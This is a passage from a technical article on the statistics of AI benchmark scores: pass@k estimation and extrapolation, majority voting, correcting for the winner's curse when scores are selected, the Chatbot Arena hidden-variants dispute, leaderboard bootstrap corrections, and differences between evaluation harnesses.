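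The lower limit follows from the same bend in the curve that makes the naive formula biased. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every task is equally hard, so pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)<sup>*k*</sup>. Rearranging this and adding the upper limit gives

$$1-(1-\text{pass@}k)^{1/k} \;\le\; \text{pass@}1 \;\le\; \text{pass@}k$$

For A, the left side is 1 − 0.2<sup>1/10</sup>, or 0.149. B's 60% falls inside A's range, so we can't tell from the published figures which system is better at a single attempt. Sampling error aside, B would be ahead with a score of 85% and behind with a score of 10%. Converting B's score to pass@10 doesn't help either, because the result could be anywhere from 60% to almost 100%. The range for pass@1 also widens with the number of attempts. A pass@5 of 80% implies a pass@1 of at least 28%, but a pass@100 of 80% implies a pass@1 of at least 1.6%.

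The reason is that an average hides how success is spread over the tasks, as it did for Systems X and Y in the first section. With a pass@1 of 50% and five attempts, the contrast is starker:

| | 0.5 chance on every task | Always solves half the tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |

Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues show three programming tasks on which their model's success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. In 100 attempts, the model would be practically certain to solve the first two tasks but would have only a 39% chance of solving the third, so the average pass@100 is about 80%. If all three tasks had a 36% success rate, the model would be practically certain to solve them all.

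The number of attempts can also change which system scores highest. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested three models, all now long superseded, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. In one attempt with the same harness, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs, GPT-4o 24.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7%. With five attempts, DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6%, more than either of the other models fixed in one. If all the bugs had been equally hard for DeepSeek's model, it would have fixed 58% in five attempts.

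According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k, because the model stops trying unusual approaches that occasionally work. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after such training on about 500 business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business scenarios. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished, although the estimates of pass^k rose more noticeably. A developer could therefore use the same runs to claim a large improvement or almost none. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to report the measure that fits their claim and never to switch measures without saying so.

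Even a full record of attempts may not give a fair pass@1, because the best settings depend on *k*. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which helps if only one has to work. If company A tuned its settings for ten attempts, the pass@1 calculated from its records is probably lower than the model's best, so comparing it with a rival's tuned pass@1 would understate the performance of A's model.

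### Predicting results for more attempts than anyone made

The unbiased estimator works only for *k* ≤ *n*. If A made 100 attempts per task and B made ten, it is safest to convert A's results to ten attempts or fewer. But someone assessing misuse may need to predict what a system would achieve in 1,000 attempts when nobody has run that many. That prediction requires an assumption about the tasks the system has not yet solved.

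On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. The average over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, because the remaining failures are increasingly on tasks with tiny success rates. Brown and colleagues found that a power law often described the result well:

$$\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that they fitted to each model and benchmark. The fit held over several orders of magnitude in many cases, but some curves departed from it, most clearly on a set of formal mathematics problems.

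Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise a common way of extrapolating, which draws a straight line through the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k*. They find four faults:

1. The estimates for different values of *k* come from the same attempts, so they are not the independent data points that ordinary regression assumes.
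2. Some of the estimates are much noisier than others, but the regression gives them all equal weight.
3. Some benchmarks may not follow a power law at all.
4. Where a power law does apply, it typically appears only at large *k*, so a small test may capture an early part of the curve with a different slope.

In their tests the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

Their alternative is to model how difficulty varies between tasks. They assume that the success rates *p<sub>i</sub>* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. (The uniform prior in the previous section is the member with *α* = *β* = 1.) The probability of seeing *s* successes in *n* attempts at a task is then

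$$\Pr(s) = \binom{n}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\; n-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software includes. The method chooses the *α* and *β* that make the recorded counts on all tasks most probable. It can then predict pass@k for any *k*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Suppose the fit gives *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1.5. The average success rate is 25%, the predicted pass@10 is 66% and the predicted pass@100 is 89%. If every task had a success rate of exactly 25%, pass@10 would be 94%.

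Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they divided attempts among tasks. Whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75% hardly affects a prediction of pass@1000, since 1,000 attempts will almost certainly solve it, but the difference between one in 100 and one in 10,000 matters a great deal. Each new attempt therefore goes to the task with the fewest successes so far or, if several tasks tie, to the one with the fewest attempts. The formula for Pr(*s*) still works when *n* differs between tasks. However, dividing all the successes in such a run by all the attempts gives a pass@1 that is too low, because hard tasks received most of the attempts.

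The methods were compared on existing records of 10,000 attempts per task from MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems, and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each method was fitted to a small part of the records and used to predict pass@k for *k* between 10 and 1,000. The beta-binomial method came closest to the measured values across the models tested. On MATH, it had the smallest average squared error for almost every combination of *k* and sampling budget. An earlier way of fitting beta distributions consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*.

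Those records could not test the predictions for success rates below about one in 10,000. A beta distribution also cannot represent a group of tasks that are truly impossible, so its predicted pass@k always climbs towards 100% as *k* grows. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark where the system has a 30% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, so the true pass@k levels off at 50%. With only a few attempts at each task, the method cannot distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones, and it predicts too high a pass@k. Concentrating the attempts on the unsolved tasks reduces this error.

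*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, November 2026) extended the approach to pass^k and added confidence intervals. The method allows a mixture of up to four beta distributions, though one was enough in 95% of fits. The paper used 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task, and predicted results for 60 attempts from only five. The table gives the average error in percentage points, measured against the unbiased estimate from all 80 attempts. Each figure averages the error for pass^60 and the error for the mean of pass@1 through pass@60.

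| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Error of naive formula | Error of beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, first collection | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Mathematics contests, second collection | 30 to 53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level questions in many fields | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The method is most useful when there are many tasks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, five attempts per problem gave 95% intervals about 25 points wide for pass@60 and 30 for pass^60. The intervals contained the 80-attempt estimate for all 20 models tested, but they are too wide to separate most competing systems. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator when there are at least *k* attempts, and the mixture only when there are fewer or for confidence intervals.

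### How someone picks the winning attempt

A task counts towards pass@k if any of the *k* attempts worked, but a user with 100 candidate answers still has to find the right one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best attempt. Their coding model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming tasks with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the benchmark's tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. A user relying on that method instead of the tests would have gained about 7 of the 40 extra percentage points.

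A perfect checker accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one. Mathematicians come close to having one when they write proofs in Lean, as do programmers who already have a thorough set of tests. Many users have no such checker. Someone who asks for a new feature usually has no tests for it yet, and users don't get a benchmark's hidden tests with the product. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests pass@k for jobs such as brainstorming, where a person can choose from several outputs, but that person has to read all *k* of them and recognise the best.

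A learned scorer, often called a reward model, is a model trained to predict which answers are good. A developer can build one into a product for users, but it makes mistakes. A majority vote returns the most common final answer among the attempts. It needs no answer key or second model, but the answers must be short enough to match exactly. It works for numbers but usually not for programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

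Brown and colleagues measured how far voting and reward-model methods fall short of a perfect checker, which would pick a correct answer whenever there was one. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and increased the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain from any of the methods they tried was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

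Voting stops improving because, with enough attempts, it settles on the model's most frequent answer. If the right answer appears 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the vote will almost always be right. But if the right answer appears 40% of the time and one wrong answer appears 45% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, and more attempts make that more likely. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy approaches a fixed limit as attempts increase. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises the limit, as long as the reward model gives higher scores to correct answers on average.

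A majority-vote score should not be compared with another system's single-attempt score, even though a user could get either kind of result. Suppose that on half of a benchmark's questions, system A gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely. On the other half, it is right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its pass@1 is 25%, but its score approaches 50% with a majority vote over many attempts. System B, with a pass@1 of 35%, looks worse than A's published 50%, but it is better at a single attempt and might gain just as much from voting.

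The reader also can't convert the vote score back to a single-attempt score. A's single-attempt success rate might be 30% or 100% on a question it gets right by vote, and 45% on one it gets wrong. A and B can be compared fairly with one attempt each, or with voting over the same number of attempts.

Guessing is also a problem for pass@k when there are few possible answers. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. Short numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model may still guess them if it gets a very large number of attempts. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% of their MATH problems correctly in one attempt and 57% within 10,000. They marked only the final answers, so some of the correct ones may have been lucky guesses.

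All these methods choose an attempt separately for each task. If a developer instead runs the whole benchmark several times and publishes the best total, that selection favors lucky runs and needs a different correction.

### When attempts are not independent

Every formula here assumes that each attempt starts fresh and has the same chance of success. That is false when a system learns from its earlier failures, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that do so, such as repairing code after reading its error messages. Such a system may do much better than it would with fresh attempts, or it may keep retrying the same failed approach. Its results on ten fresh attempts therefore don't predict how it will do with ten submissions in one long run. The assumption can also fail at temperature zero, where ten attempts may be nearly identical, so that the last nine add almost nothing to the first.

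Attempts can also share an outside cause of failure. Suppose a task depends on a website that is down on half of all days, and the system succeeds 60% of the time when the site is up. Its average success rate is 30%, so the formula gives a pass@5 of 83%. If all five attempts run on the same day, the true figure is 49%, because on half of all days every attempt fails. Files or database entries left behind by an earlier attempt can also make one attempt's result depend on another's.

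Some evaluators have applied the estimator to things that are not attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) examines a version that treats the tests of one program as separate attempts. In its example, two agents each submit one program. The first agent's program passes 4 of 10 tests, and the second's passes 2 of 5. Neither program passes all its tests, and both pass 40%, yet the misapplied formula gives the agents pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000. The second agent scores higher only because its program had fewer tests.

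Finally, the evaluator must fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the evaluator repeats the task until the system succeeds, then divides that one success by the number of attempts. The reported rate will average about 52%, because an early success ends the test before failures accumulate. If the attempts in a published result depended on one another, or their number depended on the outcome, the estimator cannot convert the result to a different number of attempts. To compare the systems, the evaluator then has to run the rival through the same procedure, with the same stopping rule and feedback.

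## Correcting a score chosen from many runs or versions

A developer can run a whole benchmark ten times and publish the best total, or train ten versions of a model and release the one that scored highest. Either way, the published score is likely to be too high because of the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

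### The expected best of n noisy scores

Suppose a developer tests *n* versions that all have a true score of *μ*, and each measured score has a standard error of *σ*. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest measured score will on average be *μ* + *σe<sub>n</sub>*, where *e<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because every version faces the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many tasks that suit this family of models, all the scores go up together, and that does nothing to decide which version comes first. With a correlation of *ρ* between the errors, we can write the score of version *i* as

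$$S_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

where *Z* is the luck that all versions share and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the luck of one version alone. Choosing the best version can only exploit the *ε<sub>i</sub>*, so

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + \sigma\,e_n\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The table uses a standard error of 1.8 points, which is what a system scoring 79% on 500 tasks would have.

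| Versions tested | *e<sub>n</sub>* | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The first few versions add most of the overstatement. Going from 1 version to 5 adds more than going from 10 to 50. The shared luck *Z* remains part of the ordinary uncertainty that the standard error already describes.

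For repeated runs of one unchanged system, *ρ* is the share of the variance that comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. System X in the first section always solves the same three quarters of the tasks, so its correlation is 1 and its developer gains nothing by running the test again. System Y has an independent 75% chance on every task, so its correlation is 0 and the full overstatement applies. A developer with ten runs of the same system can avoid the overstatement by publishing the average score.

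Averaging doesn't work for ten different versions, because the developer will release only one. Part of the winner's lead is also real, because versions differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the luck specific to each version has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best score will on average exceed the versions' mean by 1.54 × √(3² + 1.8²), or 5.4 points. Luck accounts for 1.8²/(3² + 1.8²), or 26%, of that lead, so about 4.0 points are real and 1.4 are luck.

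### Hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

A dispute about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, was mainly about how much of a winner's lead is real. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model a strength *β* such that users prefer model *i* to model *j* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*β<sub>j</sub>* − *β<sub>i</sub>*</sup>). The Arena rescales these strengths to scores of around 1,000 or more. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins just over 51%.

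*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions on the Arena at once and leaving most of the scores unpublished. To count these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

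*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the effect of selection by simulation, because the scores of Meta's hidden variants were unavailable. Its summary of findings says that testing ten variants raises the expected best score by about 100 points, but the main text of the revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. These figures imply very different spreads between variants. Dividing each gain by *e<sub>n</sub>*, the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, gives a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first and 27 for the second. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen variance. The objection is sound, because the simulated gain is proportional to the assumed standard deviation.

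Singh and colleagues also ran two live experiments. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models between them.

Chance could easily produce the 17-point gap between the identical copies. Each score had an interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if these are 95% intervals. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 15 points. Publishing the better of two identical copies would add 0.56 × 11, or about 6 points, to the score on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference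 in how much users liked them.

LMArena estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new users vote. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with the operators' criticism of the simulation, distinguishes choosing a truly better variant from choosing a lucky one. The operators consider it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find their best model.

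The estimate of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points per variant. The Aya scores were about twice as noisy, and with that much noise the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 24 points too high. Fresh votes remove this error, but only gradually if the early votes stay in the calculation. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points too high after 3,000 more. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

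The operators' first reply had stressed that they publish only the score of the model that the developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can look at the scores before deciding what to release, then quietly withdraw the rest. How the developers picked their models may not matter to a buyer choosing between two released ones, provided the effect of luck on each score has faded, but it matters a great deal to someone judging which developer builds better models. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one when the weaker family's developer could test several variants and the stronger family's developer could submit only one.

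The evidence that selection took place is therefore strong, but 100 points is a poor estimate of its effect. Based on the operators' figures and the Aya intervals, luck probably accounts for about 10 to 25 points when a developer picks from dozens of variants, and less after a few thousand new votes. Without the other variants' scores, nobody can work out how much real improvement Meta gained from its choice.

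### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

On most leaderboards, outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there were or how strongly their scores correlate. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore starts from the published lead and calculates the largest number of hidden variants the developer could have tested with the lead still counting as statistical evidence. Researchers in other sciences make a similar calculation of how many unpublished negative studies it would take to overturn a published finding.

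Suppose a developer tests *k* variants and publishes the highest score, and a rival has one published score. Let *ρ<sub>w</sub>* be the correlation between the scores of any two variants, and *ρ<sub>b</sub>* the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. To support the developer's claim, the lead must be larger than luck would plausibly produce if no variant were truly better than the rival. The hardest case to rule out is the one in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. In that case, with scores measured in units of their standard error, the chance that the best variant leads by more than *m* is

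$$\Pr(M>m) = 1-E\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-G}{s}\right)^{k}\right], \qquad s=\sqrt{1-\rho_w}, \qquad G \sim N(0,\; 1+\rho_w-2\rho_b)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *G* is the luck that affects all the leads equally, including the rival's luck. For a given *G*, the variants' remaining luck is independent, with a standard deviation of *s*. Φ raised to the power *k* is the chance that all *k* leads stay below *m*, and *E* averages this chance over *G*. Subtracting that average from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds *m*. The factor √(1 − *ρ<sub>w</sub>*) appears for the same reason as before.

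To draw the sensitivity curve, the reader assumes a floor for *ρ<sub>w</sub>*, raises *k* until this probability passes 5%, and records the last *k* before that. Repeating this for other floors gives the whole curve. For example, a value of 17 at a floor of 0.56 means that the lead would survive up to 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. This value is not an estimate of how many variants the developer tested.

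In the first section's example, A scored 79% and B 76% on the same 500 tasks, with a paired standard error of 1.6 points. A's lead is 1.87 standard errors, above the 1.64 threshold for a one-sided 5% test. The task counts give a *ρ<sub>b</sub>* of about 0.63. If A was the better of just two hidden variants with a correlation of 0.56, the formula raises the threshold to about 1.93, and the lead no longer passes. If the correlation were 0.9, the lead would still pass.

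Yang and Chen use 27 variants as their main test case because it is the only variant count on record, though it comes from Chatbot Arena and not from the leaderboards they study. With *ρ<sub>b</sub>* at 0.5, they find that 27 correlated variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how high the correlation is. That threshold is about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 2.9 for 27 independent variants. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of variants, also gives about 2.9. It is valid for any correlation but stricter than necessary when the variants are alike.

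The floor on correlation has to apply to the least similar pair of variants. A family of 26 near-copies and one very different model would have a high average correlation, but the different model would still give the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

The correlation used in the correction must also be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school math problems. When they pooled all the questions, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores gives each benchmark equal weight, and the smaller one is much noisier. GSM8K contributed 91% of the variance in the average, and the versions' correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU.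 Weighting these correlations by each benchmark's share of the variance gives about 0.45, close to the 0.46 measured for the average score.

The difference between the two correlations is large enough to make a correction badly wrong. The factor √(1 − *ρ*) is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.73 for 0.46. With ten equally good versions and a standard error of 1.8 points, a reader who used the pooled correlation of 0.90 would subtract 0.9 points when the score was actually overstated by about 2.0.

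Even the correlation of the ranked score depends on what the claim is about. The figure of 0.46 comes from treating the individual questions as the random sample. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the sample, so that questions in a subject rose and fell together, the correlation was 0.92. The higher figure would be the right one for a claim about performance on other academic subjects.

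They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models by their average score on six benchmarks. For each of 394 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, they tested whether the higher model's lead was evidence of a real advantage. In 391 pairs, ordinary noise could explain the lead, even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors.

The curve matters for the few claims that pass the ordinary test. The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. At the correlation floors Yang and Chen measured in public model families, that lead would still pass the test with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants. Passing with 27 would require a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimated quantities. The second-place model led by 3.26 standard errors, but it was so similar to its rival that the formula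 did not apply at a floor of 0.56, and only the Bonferroni correction could support the claim. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every version of the test with 27 variants.

A lead that fails the test may still be real, because failing means only that the published figures are not enough to establish the lead under the stated assumptions. The method also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before looking at any results. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer used each score to design the next variant.

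### Correcting the top of a public leaderboard

Selection can also inflate a score when developers hide nothing. The top score on a leaderboard with 173 entries is probably too high simply because it is the highest of so many. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this overstatement by resampling the tasks, a technique known as the bootstrap. The method requires a table of every entry's result on each of the *N* tasks. The procedure for first place is as follows.

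1. Draw *m* tasks at random from the *N*, allowing repeats. The researchers set *m* to *N*<sup>0.9</sup>, which is 268 for a benchmark with 500 tasks.
2. Rank all the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry that came first in this draw and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. The result is usually positive, because an entry tends to win a draw that suits it.
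4. Repeat the first three steps 5,000 times and average the results.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier and exaggerate the effect. With 268 tasks out of 500, the factor is 0.73.
6. Subtract the result from the published score of the leader.

For any rank *k*, with *B* draws, the adjustment is

$$\hat{b}(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\text{score in draw } b - \text{score on full benchmark}\right)$$

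where both scores belong to whichever entry came *k*th in draw *b*. Because each draw takes whole tasks, with every entry's result on them, the method preserves the correlations between entries and nobody has to estimate them.

The ordinary bootstrap draws *N* tasks each time, which gives misleading results when entries are nearly tied. Suppose two equally good entries differ by 1 point through luck. The ordinary bootstrap treats that point as a real difference, so the lucky entry wins too many of the draws. Drawing fewer tasks each time makes the noise larger relative to the 1-point gap, so the wins are split more evenly between the two entries.

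Xu and colleagues applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the method lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Developers could have announced these 7 as new records, even though the winner's curse alone was large enough to account for them.

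The same draws show how uncertain each entry's rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each entry, the researchers found a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws. Starting from the top, they added entries to the top tier as long as all the ranges had at least one rank in common. This put 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier, and each of them could plausibly have ranked sixth. With ranges that cover 95% of the draws, the tier grows to 24 entries.

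They checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by splitting the tasks in each one in half at random. They chose the winner and calculated its correction using one half, then compared the result with the winner's score on the other half, which was free of selection because it played no part in choosing the winner. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction, and the average error after it was 0.73 points. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks, since halving the number of tasks raises the overstatement by a factor of about 1.4.

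In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers knew every entry's true score, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction removes most of the bias but not the noise, so the 78.3% figure still needs an error bar.

Small benchmarks need the largest adjustments. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, the adjustment lowered the leader's score from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of 81 models were in the top tier. On WildBench, which has 988 tasks, the adjustment was 0.09 points. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

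The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of entries is fixed. The proof also assumes that entries fall into groups with exactly equal ability, separated by clear gaps. Real entries differ by small amounts, and Xu and colleagues warn that when those differences are about as large as the noise, the method can correct too little or too much. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are not fully independent because they come from only 12 software repositories. However, resampling whole repositories gave almost the same adjustment.

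### Which selection each method corrects

| How someone chose the score | What the reader needs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Best of a known number of runs or versions | The number, the standard error and the correlation | Subtract *σe<sub>n</sub>*√(1 − *ρ*) if the versions are equally good |
| Best of an unknown number of hidden variants | Task-by-task results for the published model and its rival, and an assumed floor for the correlation | Sensitivity curve |
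| Top entry on a public leaderboard | Task-by-task results for every entry | *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap |
| Versions built in response to scores on the test, or trained on its questions | New tasks | None that works from the existing scores |

These methods do not replace one another. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten hidden variants, which makes its score 2 points too high, and the entry then tops a public leaderboard. The bootstrap starts from the inflated score. It might subtract 0.9 points for selection among the public entries, but it would leave in the 2 points from selection among the hidden variants. The sensitivity curve addresses hidden selection but doesn't correct for someone having picked the published pair of models from a long list. It also supports only a judgement about whether the lead still counts as evidence, and doesn't produce a corrected score.

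Testing the chosen version independently on new tasks removes all the selection in the table. Rerunning it on the old tasks can reveal luck in its attempts, but not luck in how well the tasks suited it. Suppose one of ten variants won because the benchmark happened to include several tasks that it was unusually good at. It would solve those tasks again in a second run, and its score would stay high. A developer with only one set of tasks can choose the version on one half and report its score on the other. Using half the tasks increases the standard error, which for a system scoring 79% rises from 1.8 points on 500 tasks to 2.6 on 250.

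### Do developers overstate their own scores?

The best direct evidence against marking down every score a developer publishes comes from Epoch AI, which compared eight published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with results from its own runs. It chose one leading model per developer, all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
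|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference was larger than one standard error, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also looked for signs that developers had published majority-vote scores as if they were ordinary ones, and found none.

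The result rules out large exaggerations on this benchmark. But a published score would have failed the test only if it exceeded Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points, and most of the overstatements calculated in this section are smaller than that. The Mistral figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. The other seven published scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven are higher. If the errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1 point, so the data fit both honest reporting and an average overstatement of 2 or 3 points.

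The check also can't detect every kind of selection, because Epoch AI tested the released models on the same benchmark. If a developer had run one model ten times and published the best total, Epoch AI's new runs would tend to score lower. But if the developer had tested 27 variants on GPQA Diamond and released the one that happened to suit those questions, Epoch AI's score would be high too. The same applies if a model had seen the questions during training. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed the check, but that isn't evidence about the hidden variants on Chatbot Arena, where the scores came from users' votes.

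For a benchmark of short questions with fixed answers, a reader can reasonably take a major developer's figure as accurate to within a few points. That is usually accurate enough to separate a model at 87% from one at 71%, but not from one at 85%. This margin is less reliable for tests in which a model works through many steps with software tools, because developers and outside evaluators often run those tests with different harnesses. The scores can then differ by far more than 3 points even if nobody has selected which scores to report.

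## Allowing for differences in the software around the model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning benchmarks, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games: 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Correcting for luck or the number of attempts would not reconcile the scores, because a model in a different harness is a different system. To compare two models scored in different harnesses, a reader has to know what each harness did and whether the difference would have affected both models equally.

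### What a harness does

A harness runs in a loop. It assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies, adds the result to its record and starts again. It stops when the model submits an answer or the harness reaches a limit. How the harness handles each of these steps can raise or lower the score.

The prompt contains the task, some instructions, a list of available actions and part of the record so far. Even small instructions can matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on questions with short factual answers. One harness instructs the model to return only the answer, because a marking program that expects a number may reject the same number inside a sentence. The harness then has to interpret the reply. The harness described in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent* accepts either ordinary text that names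 an available action or structured data with exactly one action. A model that tends to send several moves at once may waste turns, even if all the moves are good.

Tools extend what a model can do only if they work with that model. Starace used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which did not let Gemini 3.1 Pro use Google's own web search alongside other tools. Google had already lifted that restriction, but Inspect still applied it. On the one question Starace tested, the run crashed before he patched Inspect and gave the right answer afterwards. An evaluator who didn't investigate could have recorded the crash as Gemini's failure.

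The harness also determines what information carries over between steps, because each request to the model contains only the text the harness sends. Many models write private reasoning before they reply. If the harness keeps only the replies, later requests include the model's earlier moves without the reasoning behind them.

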